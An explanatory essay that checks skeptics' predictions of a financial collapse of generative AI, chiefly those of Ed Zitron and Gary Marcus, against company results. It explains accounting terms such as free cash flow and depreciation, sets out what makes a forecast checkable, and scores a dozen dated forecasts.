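# Predictions that generative AI would collapse financially, checked against company results

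## The claim that generative AI would fail as a business

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or video on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors put billions of dollars into AI labs, companies that mainly build and sell AI models (here chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic). Since 2023, some skeptics have argued that investors will never recover most of this money. They predict that generative AI will fail as a business and that investors will realize it rather suddenly. Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus have probably done the most to spread this prediction.

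### Who the skeptics are

Zitron, a British publicist, runs the public relations firm EZPR from Las Vegas, and his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, started with 300 readers, according to Molloy (2025). By October 2025, when *Wired* profiled him, the newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and his weekly podcast, *Better Offline*, had reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows, according to passages quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). Ten months later, Zitron put the newsletter's readership near 115,000 in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026). Nobody outside iHeartRadio, which owns the podcast, seems to know how many people listen to it. The company declined to give a profile writer the number, according to an excerpt published by Talking Biz News.

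Zitron says he came late to AI. His newsletter began as a hobby alongside his day job, and by August 2026 he had been writing about AI for a little under three years. He already had a theory of the technology industry, which he calls the Rot Economy. It holds that firms put growth ahead of everything else and make their products worse as a result. In this theory, big firms turn to generative AI when they have run out of other ways to grow.

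Longreads (2025) pointed out that he was the industry's angriest critic but still worked as a publicist for mostly tech clients, some of them in AI. By August 2026 he said he no longer really did that work, and described his paid newsletter and podcast as his business. His living now depends on readers who come to him for attacks on AI, which is a reason to check his figures but hardly one to assume they are wrong.

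Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He has a doctorate from MIT and sold a machine-learning company to Uber. His *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, from August 2024, lists his credentials as a forecaster, including a 2012 *New Yorker* article on the weaknesses of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, an August 2023 essay asking whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud, and seven predictions he made in March 2024 about how that year would go. He thinks AI could be very valuable, but not generative AI. He favors a "neurosymbolic" approach, which tries to build in human-style logic instead of relying on training with enormous datasets.

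His audience is harder to count than Zitron's, but it includes powerful people. In 2023 he sat beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a US Senate hearing, according to the AFP profile in The Star, *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*. In November 2026 he warned live on CNBC that the whole thing might fall apart.

### The argument they share

Stripped of the swearing (Zitron's) and the credentials (Marcus's), the argument is short:

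1. Generative AI models cost a great deal to train and to run.
2. They have stopped improving much.
3. Nobody has found a use for them that brings in enough to cover the cost.
4. So the labs live on investors' money, and investors will eventually lose patience.

The fullest early version of this claim is Zitron's *Pop Culture*, from July 2024, which relies heavily on a report from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The report's main source on cost was Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, who argued that the internet was cheap from the start and replaced expensive ways of selling things, whereas generative AI replaces low-wage work with very expensive machinery. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to serve to one more customer, while a model needs chips and electricity for every answer. Covello also doubted that costs would fall far, because Nvidia, which makes most of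 the chips, had no rival strong enough to force prices down.

Zitron argued, partly on technical grounds, that the models had peaked. He cited research suggesting that steady gains in performance require exponentially more training data, and he thought the labs were running out of data. He also argued that a system that produces likely-sounding text has no real knowledge, and that making it bigger would not give it any. He went on to argue that generative AI had no "killer app", a use so valuable that people buy the technology just to have it. Covello added that if every company can buy the same efficiency, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and none of them can raise prices.

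Zitron expected the generative AI boom to end with shareholders punishing Microsoft or Google for spending so much for so little revenue. This would follow a run of bad news, culminating in the failure of a well-known AI company.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about improvement. If models keep getting better, uses that were unprofitable in 2024 may become profitable, and high spending looks more like an ordinary bet on a growing product. In August 2026, Zitron conceded that models can do more than they used to and can speed up small pieces of work, but he still called their cost inexcusable.

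Marcus also makes a version of the claim that doesn't depend on the models stalling. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he traces this argument back to 2023. He argues that the labs all use similar techniques on similar data, so none of them can build a "moat", a lasting advantage that competitors can't copy. Without one, they compete on price and the profit disappears. He told AFP in 2025 that nobody would make much money from the models "because they're expensive to run, and everybody has the same product." Even a wonderful technology can have this problem. Airlines, for example, fly people across oceans but have often struggled to make money. This version of the argument seems stronger because evidence that models have improved doesn't refute it. Marcus does concede that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

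### Three claims that people run together

People who say "the AI bubble will burst" could mean at least three things. They might mean that the AI labs will run out of money. They might mean that share prices and investment will crash, which is closer to the usual sense of "bubble", a period when asset prices are far higher than the assets' future earnings justify. Or they might be making the much bolder claim that large technology firms such as Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet are in decline and that AI is their last attempt to reverse it.

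Zitron makes all of these claims in his December 2024 essay *Godot Isn't Making it*. He calls OpenAI a terrible business, on course to lose more than $5 billion that year, with no proof that it can bring its costs down. He predicts that one of the giants will "blink" and cut its spending. He expects "a bloodbath in big tech stocks" once the bubble pops, because investors will see that these firms have no big ideas left. He presents each event as leading to the next, so it's easy to take evidence for one prediction as evidence for all of them.

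But one part of the claim can be true while another is false. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a large customer and much of the value of an investment, but it would still sell Windows, Office and cloud computing to everybody else. If AI share prices halved, a lab with a few years' cash could carry on. Pointing to big tech's profits therefore answers only the skeptics' claim about big tech. If Meta sells more advertising every year, that is strong evidence that Meta isn't dying but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI can cover its costs.

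On November 16, 2026, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that the bubble looked to have popped. Much of his evidence was about share prices. Oracle's, for instance, had fallen around 61% since he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". But three days later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Since the end of October, Nvidia had lost its chief executive and its shares had fallen more than 29%, despite strong quarterly results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026).

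AI stocks were falling sharply while Anthropic raised a record sum by selling shares, and the leading chip seller was doing good business even as its own shares sank. The share sale is evidence against the idea that investors had already lost patience. It cannot show that Anthropic will ever cover its own costs, because the money came from investors, and skeptics say the labs depend on that money.

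The claims are still partly linked. Marcus argues that Nvidia has been financing many of the companies that buy its chips, and that it can't keep selling to customers who never turn a profit. If he's right, financial trouble at the labs would spread to their suppliers. How far it would spread depends on how much of each supplier's revenue comes from the labs, which requires separate evidence.

### Profit, cash and $100 of chips

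Much of the dispute depends on a few accounting terms, which both sides can use in ways that mislead others and sometimes themselves. An example with an invented company makes the terms easier to follow.

The firm buys $100 of chips and rents out their computing power. The $100 is capital expenditure, which means spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Customers pay the firm $50 a year, which is its revenue, before any costs. Electricity and staff cost $20 a year.

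The firm expects the chips to last five years, so its accountants spread the $100 cost over that period, deducting $20 a year as depreciation. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including depreciation, so the firm makes a profit of 50 − 20 − 20 = $10 a year, starting in the first year.

The firm's cash fell by $70 in the first year, even though it made a $10 profit. It received $50 from customers and spent $20 on running costs, which left $30 of cash from operations, but it also paid $100 for the chips. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure in the same period, so it was $30 − $100 = −$70.

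In each of the next four years the firm earns another $10 of profit and takes in $30 of cash, and by the end of the fifth year both measures total $50. Depreciation only changes when the cost is counted, so the earlier gap between profit and cash doesn't mean anyone is cheating.

The gap becomes serious when the firm keeps expanding. Say it doubles its chip purchases every year, and every chip earns at the same rate as the first batch:

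| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital expenditure | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| Revenue | $50 | $150 | $350 |
| Running costs | $20 | $60 | $140 |
| Depreciation | $20 | $60 | $140 |
| Operating income | $10 | $30 | $70 |
| Free cash flow | −$70 | −$110 | −$190 |

Operating income rises sevenfold over three years, while the firm spends $370 more cash than it takes in. An admirer who cites the operating income and a critic who cites the free cash flow are both accurate. Which figure better describes the firm's prospects depends on whether customers will still be paying for those chips in years four and five.

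The $10 profit also depends on the chips lasting that long. If they are worthless after three years, the proper depreciation charge on the first $100 is about $33 a year, and the profit becomes a loss of about $3. This change comes entirely from the estimate of the chips' lifespan, since the customers and the cash coming in each year are the same.

Net income is operating income adjusted for interest, taxes, and gains or losses on investments. If the firm has operating income of $10 and pays $2 in interest and $2 in tax, its net income is $6. If it also owns a stake in an AI lab and the stake's value rises by $15 on paper, its net income rises to $21, ignoring any tax on the gain, even though it has sold no more computing power and received no more cash. A fall in the stake's value would lower net income in the same way. Operating income is therefore usually a better guide to how a firm's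 own business is doing when the firm owns part of a lab.

These measures apply to different claims. Cash, rather than reported profit, determines whether a lab runs out of money, because a lab can lose money for years if investors keep funding it. Decline at a large technology firm should eventually appear in its revenue and operating income. Share prices reflect what buyers expect a company to earn in future, so they can crash while every figure in its accounts is rising.

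### Dan Luu's review

The current round of the argument began in 2026 with Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu, a programmer and essayist who had earlier graded the forecasts of famous futurists, reviewed the predictions of Zitron, "the most widely cited AI skeptic I've seen", and judged both the predictions and the reasoning behind them wrong. The most detailed example was Zitron's 2024 description of Meta as "kind of a dying company", which Luu compared with the company's several years of rising revenue and profit.

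One reply that Tsai collected came from a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, who thought Zitron was right about several things. The commenter argued that the labs' revenue probably won't grow enough to pay for their commitments, because heavy users will move to cheaper models. Meta's accounts, however healthy, can't confirm or refute that prediction about the labs.

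## What makes a prediction of collapse checkable

Suppose somebody predicts that Microsoft's shares will close at least 30% below today's price before the end of next year. When the time comes, anyone can look up the answer. If the prediction is only that the AI bubble will burst, people can argue about the answer for as long as they like. The forecast about Microsoft has five parts that make it checkable:

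1. a subject (Microsoft's shares)
2. a measure (the closing price)
3. a threshold (30% below today's price)
4. a date (the end of next year)
5. a source of data (the stock exchange's published prices)

A prediction needs a source of data to check it against, which is easy to forget and, for AI labs, can be the hardest part to supply. In 2024 OpenAI was a private company and didn't have to publish accounts as a listed company does, so two people could agree on the exact wording of a forecast about its losses and still have no way to settle it. The estimate that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year came from The Information, a technology news site that had seen internal figures.

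### "Might", "eventually" and "never"

In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), Marcus wrote that Microsoft, whose shares had risen by nearly half that year, "might see a stock slump". No later share price could refute this, because even if the shares had doubled, it would still be true that they might have slumped. He also wrote that Nvidia "might also fall", and that "the bubble could easily burst" for the whole field if nobody stopped the models from making things up. He came closest to a checkable forecast when he wrote that the smaller AI startups "might well eventually collapse" if they took in only tens or hundreds of millions of dollars year after year. This gives a measure and a rough threshold, but it sets no date and doesn't commit to a collapse even if revenue stays that low.

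This is an honest way to write about something uncertain, and Marcus said it was hard to put odds on any of it. But no rise in share prices could have proved the essay wrong, so it doesn't deserve much credit when they fall.

Without a date, "the bubble will burst" is as safe a prediction as "the bubble might burst", though it sounds much bolder. A crash would confirm it, but ten good years wouldn't refute it, because the crash could still come later. A prediction that something will never happen needs no date, because a single event can refute it at any time, though it can never be confirmed. In August 2025, for example, Zitron wrote that going public would be "nigh-on impossible" for OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 counts heavily against that prediction.

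Luu ran into both problems when he scored Zitron's predictions. He left out a claim that progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) would never happen, because nobody could ever mark it correct. He also left out a claim that a certain company would have to add subscriptions, because nobody could ever mark it wrong. Zitron had implied that the subscriptions would come soon, but "soon" is too vague to check.

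Some statements don't describe a future event at all. In IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, Zitron says we are "very much in the desperation phase of the AI bubble". It is hard to think of a number that would show whether this is true.

Undated predictions are also easy to repeat. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) says Zitron "called the top repeatedly" and lists six occasions. If he meant within a few months each time, he has been wrong repeatedly. A strict scorer can't mark any of the six as a failure if he gave no date, but that seems far too generous, because an ordinary reader who heard six times that the end was near would reasonably feel misled.

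### What would count as a collapse

Even a forecast with a date needs a definition of collapse. *AI Bubble 2027* (Zitron, 2025) described the bubble bursting as a series of events in which big tech pulls away, investment dries up and the AI companies wither because they can't raise money, go public or sell to anybody. That is a reasonable description of a collapse, but it combines several measures that needn't all move together.

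Imagine that the next two years go as follows:

| Measure | Threshold for "collapse" | What happens | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Nvidia's shares stay 50% below their peak for six months | They stay 60% below it for eight months | Yes |
| AI revenue | The labs' combined revenue falls for a full year | It grows by 20% a year | No |
| Failure of a leading lab | OpenAI or Anthropic files for bankruptcy | Microsoft buys OpenAI cheaply, just before it runs out of cash | No |
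| Capital expenditure | The four biggest spenders cut their total by 25% in a year | They cut it by 30% | Yes |

A skeptic who called this a crash and an AI enthusiast who called it a wobble could both cite figures in support. The answer in the row about the labs depends entirely on wording, and it would change to yes if the threshold were "stops being an independent company". Zitron would presumably prefer that wording, since in August 2026 he listed a Microsoft takeover as one way OpenAI could die.

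In November 2026, whether a collapse had happened depended on the definition. The falls in Nvidia's and Oracle's shares both counted as collapses with a threshold of 25%, but only Oracle's did with a threshold of 50%. If collapse means that a leading lab fails, it hadn't started. Marcus could write that the bubble looked to have popped, but it hadn't by Zitron's 2025 definition, which required OpenAI or Anthropic to fail first.

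The starting price matters as well. Suppose a skeptic says a $100 share is in a bubble, and the share climbs to $300 before falling to $150. That is a 50% fall from the peak, but anyone who bought at $100 is still up 50%. A forecaster predicting a crash should say in advance whether to measure the fall from the peak or from the price on the day of the forecast.

It also helps to say how long the fall must last, since volatile shares can drop sharply and recover within weeks. Even a deep, lasting fall may be weak evidence about the business itself. Amazon's shares lost 92% of their value between 2000 and 2002, but a forecast that the company would collapse would have been badly wrong, since it then became one of the largest retailers in the world.

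A prediction can avoid arguments about percentages by letting outside judges decide whether a collapse has happened. A post on an online forum suggested that the bubble has popped if five major newspapers all say so, or if at least 90% of financial experts in a credible survey agree. But newspapers rarely announce on a particular day that a bubble has popped, and they may all be following the same share prices.

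### Two forecasts with dates

A commenter on the same forum made a forecast that is easier to check than those of most professional pundits, because it has a subject, a rough date and a number for confidence. The commenter was 85–95% sure that AI was in a bubble and expected it to burst within about three years, by the end of 2028 or not much later.

The prediction still lacks a probability for its timing and a definition of "burst". The commenter's 85–95% applies to AI being in a bubble, not to the bubble bursting on time. If the chance of a bubble is 90%, and the chance that a bubble would burst by the end of 2028 is 80%, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, well below the commenter's range. Defining "burst" as "Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet shares all spend three months at least 40% below their peaks" would let anyone check whether it had happened, even if they would have chosen a different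 threshold.

The other forecast is about a single company. In an opinion piece that appears in MacDailyNews' *Sam Altman's OpenAI could go bankrupt in the next 18 months* (2026), the writer bets that OpenAI "runs out of money" over the following 18 months. The page dates from mid-January 2026, so the deadline is about mid-July 2027. The writer argues that Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of their older businesses while OpenAI can't. It's unclear whether an emergency sale would count as running out of money, but the forecast is wrong if investors keep OpenAI going past the deadline.

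### Collapse, or raise a lot more money

Zitron's best-known forecast about OpenAI avoids that risk. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, from July 2024, he argued that OpenAI couldn't last more than a few years without extraordinary amounts of new money and several technical breakthroughs. He wrote that he was not saying OpenAI "will for sure collapse", and that he believed it would raise another huge round of funding, though people often remember the piece as a prediction of collapse.

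Luu summarizes the forecast as a claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. He left it unscored because he thinks a forecaster could reasonably have given it a probability of 99.9% or more. A company whose costs exceed its revenue has to cover the difference, and if it can't, it shuts down or somebody buys it. OpenAI expected to keep losing money, so the forecast could fail only if the company started covering its own costs almost at once or lived for years on the cash it already had.

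Someone who thought OpenAI had a 1% chance of failing by 2026 and someone who thought the chance was 90% would both have accepted the statement. A forecast that both accept can't help anyone decide between their views. Including many such forecasts in somebody's record can also make the record look much better than it is.

But Luu's summary makes the essay sound emptier than it was. Zitron wrote that to survive for longer than two years, OpenAI would have to do four things besides raising money: manage its awkward relationship with Microsoft, cut the cost of its models enormously, find entirely new uses for them, and make those uses valuable enough to justify the spending. OpenAI was still operating when the two years ended in July 2026, so either it had done all five things or Zitron was wrong about what survival required.

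His either/or prediction held, but its thresholds are too loose to tell which outcome occurred. It required costs to fall "by a factor of thousands of percent", though a cost can't fall by more than 100%. It also required uses that no AI researcher had even hypothesized, which would be very hard to check. A bolder prediction within it was much clearer, and it failed. He thought OpenAI would raise one more giant round, but that doing so several times was "very, very unlikely". By his own later account, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, began a $40 billion round in early 2025 and agreed one of $122 billion in March 2026.

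After OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, Zitron noted in *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* that the company had raised the largest venture-backed sum ever, "as I predicted in late July". He did predict a huge round and deserves credit for it, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI will collapse, because people who expected it to thrive also expected it to raise money.

Zitron was still using the same form two years later, in August 2026, when he wrote that there were "only two eventualities": OpenAI becomes the most successful company of all time, or it runs out of money at some point. This leaves out many outcomes in between. For example, OpenAI might renegotiate its contracts, spend less and end up as an ordinary large company. And because "at some point" sets no deadline, OpenAI's survival can't settle the prediction, however long it lasts.

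### Who picks the predictions

If a writer makes 100 checkable predictions and half come true, a critic can list ten that failed and a fan can list ten that succeeded. Every item on both lists would be accurate, but the success rate would be 0% on one and 100% on the other, so neither list is any use for estimating how often the writer is right.

Many lists of these predictions come from critics of the people who made them. On Hacker News, simianwords collected Zitron's predictions so that readers could judge his record. One is his 2024 remark that he saw no signs that the design behind today's models could do significantly more than it already did. Zitron did write that, and it has proved badly wrong. But simianwords then asks whether Zitron is someone who gets predictions right, which suggests that simianwords had already decided he isn't.

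Luu worried about this when he saw a list of Zitron's failed predictions from r/accelerate, a Reddit forum whose members tend to favor faster AI progress. He couldn't tell whether the poster had chosen fairly. One entry said Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but when Luu read the original, he found the either/or prediction instead. He thought either bias or an honest mistake could explain the list, and he didn't think the poster had chosen especially bad predictions.

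So he made his own list by asking ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then reading or skimming the posts it linked to. He thought ChatGPT had misread some posts in ways that made Zitron look wrong. He removed predictions that could not be refuted or were bound to come true, and scored the rest only if they had already resolved.

This sample is better than a collection of somebody's worst moments, but it isn't random. Nobody knows how ChatGPT chose the predictions. It probably favors those that people quote and argue about, which are likely to be dramatic. Luu's filters also affect the score. Throwing out near-certain predictions lowers it by removing easy successes, while throwing out vague ones raises it by removing some that most readers would call failures. The result is good evidence that Zitron has made a number of confident mistakes, but it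 doesn't show what share of all his predictions failed, because nobody has counted them all.

Luu took the subjects of his earlier review from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he didn't choose them himself. With Zitron, he started with one very popular man whose failures were already circulating online. We could therefore learn little about AI skeptics in general from Zitron's score, even if it were perfect. A fairer test might take every forecast from every fifth newsletter and have one person record them before another checks the outcomes. Luu agrees that a team of independent raters would do the job better, but he doubts that anyone would want it.

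Anyone checking a prediction should go back to the original post. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* notes, as a criticism, "a vast difference between what he actually writes and what people remember", since the originals are angrier and more conspiratorial. Memory can also make a forecast seem bolder than it was, as happened in the Reddit list. Luu first took one prediction to be about OpenAI's GPT-5 model, but corrected this after a reader persuaded him that it was probably about GPT-4.5.

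A more basic disagreement is whether loose verbal claims belong in a track record at all. In a long forum argument about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, one participant wanted to reserve the phrase "track record" for long series of numerical forecasts, like those on the forecasting site Metaculus. An opponent pointed out that the same person had promoted a post about Yudkowsky's mistakes, most of which weren't numerical forecasts either. The participant replied that almost no pundit makes forecasts anyone can score, so a ban on discussing other claims would put nearly all pundits beyond criticism.

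Both had a point. Loose claims are evidence about how somebody thinks, but the successes and the failures have to face the same rule. Marcus, for instance, has listed his August 2023 "dud" essay among his credentials as a forecaster. If the essay counts, then so do its sentences about Microsoft and Nvidia, whichever way those shares went. (The author of the post about Yudkowsky later conceded that it should have explained how the examples came to be on the list, which is the same problem that Luu had with Reddit.)

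### From dates to conditions

In November 2025, Zitron stood by an earlier prediction but said he now thought "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and preferred to set out the terms on which the bubble would pop. Luu quotes this and observes that Zitron then made relatively fewer dated claims and many more that nothing could refute. Luu wonders whether Zitron was reacting to having been wrong so often. That's plausible, but Luu doesn't give a count, and the change wasn't sudden, since Zitron was already "hesitant to make any direct timelines" in August 2025.

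His reason was that investors' mood sustained the bubble. If investors were ignoring the figures, nobody could use the figures to predict when they would stop. This is reasonable, and many people who were right about a bubble have been wrong about when it would end. But it's a reason to give a wide range of dates, not to leave dates out. The forum commenter also thought that timing a bubble was nearly impossible, but still said "by about the end of 2028".

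Specific conditions can be useful even without dates. Zitron's August 2025 list of what has to happen for the bubble to burst includes some good examples. One is that OpenAI or Anthropic has to die. Another is that Meta, Google, Amazon or Microsoft has to stop its spending spree and say it is doing so at least partly because it has built enough. If these things never happen, then by his own account the bubble never burst. He still gave a rough date, using a venture capitalist's estimate of when the industry's funding would run out to suggest that things would have "truly collapsed" by around February 2027.

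Other conditions are much weaker. Zitron said that Nvidia's growth had to slow, but he didn't say by how much, and any company growing that fast will slow eventually. He also allowed that the market might not care. In an earlier podcast episode, transcribed by Metacast, he had said that even terrible results from Nvidia might not burst the bubble. He returned to the subject in about December 2025 in *Premium*, an edition for paying subscribers. He thought then that the end "could be weeks or months or another year" away, and he found it hard to say what bursting would look like.

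In August 2026 Zitron admitted that he might have underestimated OpenAI's staying power, and joked that he of all people should know how foolhardy it was to say when it might collapse. But he also wrote that, to prove him wrong, OpenAI would have to take in more revenue than Meta's $200 billion a year and meet obligations of more than $800 billion, both within three years. The deadline is slightly unclear because the revenue forecast he was testing was for 2030, but this is far more checkable than "the bubble will burst".

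Zitron's test is the wrong one for collapse, because his prediction could pass it while OpenAI stayed in business. For example, OpenAI could reach $150 billion a year, persuade its suppliers to accept smaller contracts and turn a profit.

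## Dated and numbered predictions, and what happened

Many of the skeptics' forecasts have a date or a figure, and most of those have come due. Marcus and Zitron made the best known. Others came from Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, the research firm Gartner, and the bank Barclays, which was describing Wall Street analysts' expectations. The table lists twelve, with the open ones at the end.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
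|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zitron: AI has three quarters to prove itself | End of 2024 | Big tech's revenue and AI funding both grew | Wrong |
| Mid-2024 | Covello: investors may lose enthusiasm if uses stay unclear | End of 2025 | Uses became clearer | Not tested |
| Mid-2024 | Gartner: companies will drop 30% of generative AI projects after a trial | End of 2025 | No full count exists | Unsettled |
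| Mid-2024 | Barclays, on analysts' views: big tech will take in about $20 billion a year from AI | 2026 | About $35 billion in 2025, by Zitron's estimate | Too low |
| July 2024 | Zitron: Character.AI is among the likeliest AI companies to fail | No date | Google hired away its leaders in August 2024 | Right |
| August 2024 | Marcus: the bubble will collapse, "likely before the end of the calendar year" | End of 2024 | No collapse | Wrong |
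| 2025 | Zitron: Google's target of 500 million Gemini users is absurd | End of 2025 | 750 million | Wrong |
| 2025 | Zitron: Cursor can't plausibly sell for $10 billion | Date of sale | Sold for $60 billion in 2026 | Wrong |
| Late 2025 | Zitron: the bubble will pop "No later than Q2 2026" | June 30, 2026 | Neither of his conditions for a pop occurred | Wrong |
| December 2025 | Zitron: the bubble bursts in 2026 | End of 2026 | | Open |
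| August 2025 | Zitron: things will have "truly collapsed" | About February 2027 | | Open |
| 2026 | Zitron: Oracle needs $70 billion a year from OpenAI to survive | About 2030 | | Open |

Seven of these forecasts have a clear outcome, and six of the seven were wrong. In all six cases, AI companies attracted more money, users or revenue than the forecaster expected. These mistakes aren't independent, because anyone who badly underestimated the demand for AI in 2024 would have got most of the six wrong. Three of the six come from Luu's list, so we can't use the tally to judge how often either man is right in general.

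### The collapse Marcus expected in 2024

In August 2024, just after sending *Wired* an essay predicting that the AI bubble would collapse in 2025, Marcus decided that he had been too cautious. He wrote in his newsletter that the collapse was "days or weeks from now, not months", but a few paragraphs later he gave a looser deadline, "likely before the end of the calendar year".

His main reason was that generative AI didn't work very well and perhaps never would. He also thought that investors had far overvalued the previous year's favorites, often at a couple of hundred times their earnings. He predicted a financial collapse in which the tools would survive, but investors might stop paying at the same rate, and companies valued at billions might fold or end up "stripped for parts".

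No such collapse came by the end of 2024. OpenAI completed its record funding round in October, and within months it was raising a much bigger one. Marcus (2025) wrote in *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, published in March 2025, that the deflation of the bubble "may have already started", which could hardly have been true if the bubble had collapsed in 2024. The 2025 date he had withdrawn also failed, since investors agreed to a still larger round in March 2026.

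By writing "likely," Marcus allowed for error. If he meant 70%, he should expect to be wrong three times in ten, and one miss would be weak evidence against his judgment. But he wrote "days or weeks" without a hedge, followed it with "No joke," and asked readers to believe it because of his record as a forecaster.

Around September 2025, Marcus published an update on how well his warnings had held up. It covered the limits of making models bigger, copyright disputes, AI-generated misinformation and deaths linked to chatbots. He deserves credit for several of those warnings. But he left out his prediction of a financial collapse, which hadn't happened, so the update is a poor guide to his record on financial predictions.

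### Other forecasts from mid-2024

Covello's prediction was more cautious and allowed more time. He said investor enthusiasm "may begin to fade" if important uses didn't become clearer within 12 to 18 months, a period that ended around the end of 2025. Zitron reported this and said he thought Covello was "being optimistic."

Covello's forecast applied only if AI's uses stayed unclear, and they didn't, so it can't be marked right or wrong. According to The Argument, by spring 2026 about 30% of Fortune 500 companies had contracts with a leading AI startup, and more than half of Americans used a chatbot at least once a week. Those figures date from a few months after Covello's deadline, but adoption on that scale can't all have begun in January. Zitron's addition failed, because OpenAI's funding rounds got much bigger during those 18 months.

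Covello also thought that healthy corporate profits would probably keep the bubble going until the technology industry hit harder times. This prediction has held up better than any of the dated ones. It also explains why someone could be right that companies were spending too much and still lose money betting on a crash.

Zitron's *Burst Damage*, published in August 2024, includes two more forecasts from that summer. It cites a *Washington Post* report that, according to Barclays, Wall Street expected big tech to spend about $60 billion a year developing AI models by 2026 and take in only about $20 billion a year from AI. A year later, Zitron estimated the 2025 AI revenue of Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft at about $35 billion, which he thought was dismal. Even by this skeptic's estimate, 2025 revenue was 75% higher than the forecast for 2026. The analysts were right that spending would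 far exceed revenue, which is why Zitron had cited them.

Gartner predicted that by the end of 2025, companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after a small trial to see whether the idea worked. This is hard to check because companies rarely publish lists of the projects they drop. In August 2025, Zitron cited an MIT study in which 95% of organizations got "zero return" from generative AI. That study can't show whether Gartner was right, because a company can keep an unprofitable project running for years or abandon a promising one.

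### Zitron's terms for a pop

Zitron had been predicting a collapse since March 2024, when he gave AI three quarters to prove itself and warned of damage to the biggest technology companies' revenues. It's hard to say what would count as AI proving itself, but revenues at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all grew by at least 14% in 2024, according to figures Luu collected.

He wrote *Burst Damage* after a bad week for technology shares. He estimated that investors in AI stocks had lost $2.6 trillion, and he called August 2 the AI boom's "Black Friday". He thought the next month would be critical. He wrote that the boom might continue for another quarter if no big cloud company changed course within three months.

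Zitron reasoned that shareholders wouldn't tolerate the cost for long. Microsoft had spent $19 billion in one quarter, nearly all on cloud computing and AI, and made a profit of about $22 billion. He expected one of the tech giants to cut back, but they spent more. Amazon's capital expenditure went from about $48 billion in 2023 to an expected $116 billion in 2025. Both Amazon figures are Zitron's. He gave the second in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

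The essay also contains a usable definition. Zitron said the bubble would have popped if either of two things happened:

1. The major cloud companies cut their spending on generative AI in a public and significant way.
2. OpenAI or Anthropic collapsed, which could mean a takeover on bad terms, drastic cuts to what the company offered, or a forced move to a cheaper kind of business.

Neither condition mentions share prices. (Zitron's remark that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" comes from this essay, so it dates from August 2024, not November 2025. He went back to giving dates afterwards.)

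He also listed eight warning signs, among them price increases at OpenAI or Anthropic, layoffs, investors losing interest, and "a big, stupid magic trick" to win back attention. In August 2025 he wrote that many of them had come true. Both labs had raised prices and limited customers' usage, Meta was considering shrinking its AI team, and he counted the launch of GPT-5 as one of several magic tricks. But both labs were still in business and about to raise more money.

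Most of these signs also appear in booms that continue. A company may raise prices because it is desperate, or because it has more customers than it can serve. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of a collapse in the next year, and that labs raise prices in 90% of the years that lead to a collapse and in 75% of the years that don't. A price increase should then raise your estimate from 20% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.60), or about 23%. Even several signs like this would be rather weak evidence, especially if they tend to occur together.

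One of Zitron's signs was much more specific, and he got it right. In July 2024 he suggested that a well-known AI company would fail early on, and that Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, was among the most likely. Within weeks, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its leaders and about 30 researchers, paying its investors $2.5 billion. Zitron called what remained "effectively dead". The Information had already hinted that Character.AI might sell itself, but Zitron named both the company and the problem. He was wrong to treat its fate as the start of a general collapse.

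### Gemini and Cursor

Google wanted its Gemini chatbot to have 500 million users by the end of 2025. According to Luu, Zitron called this target "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired" and named the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as that person.

Zitron based his doubt on a figure from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. He reported in *The Generative AI Con* in February 2025 that Gemini's website had an estimated 47.3 million visitors in January. Google would have needed to increase that number more than tenfold in under a year.

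By late 2025, Alphabet was reporting more than 650 million monthly users, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Luu gives 750 million for the end of the year, 50% above the target. Willison presumed that Alphabet's number included the phone apps as well as the website. If so, Zitron had compared a target for the whole product with the traffic to only one part of it. Outsiders can't easily check Google's count, but Google would still have hit its target if a third of the 750 million users had been counted wrongly.

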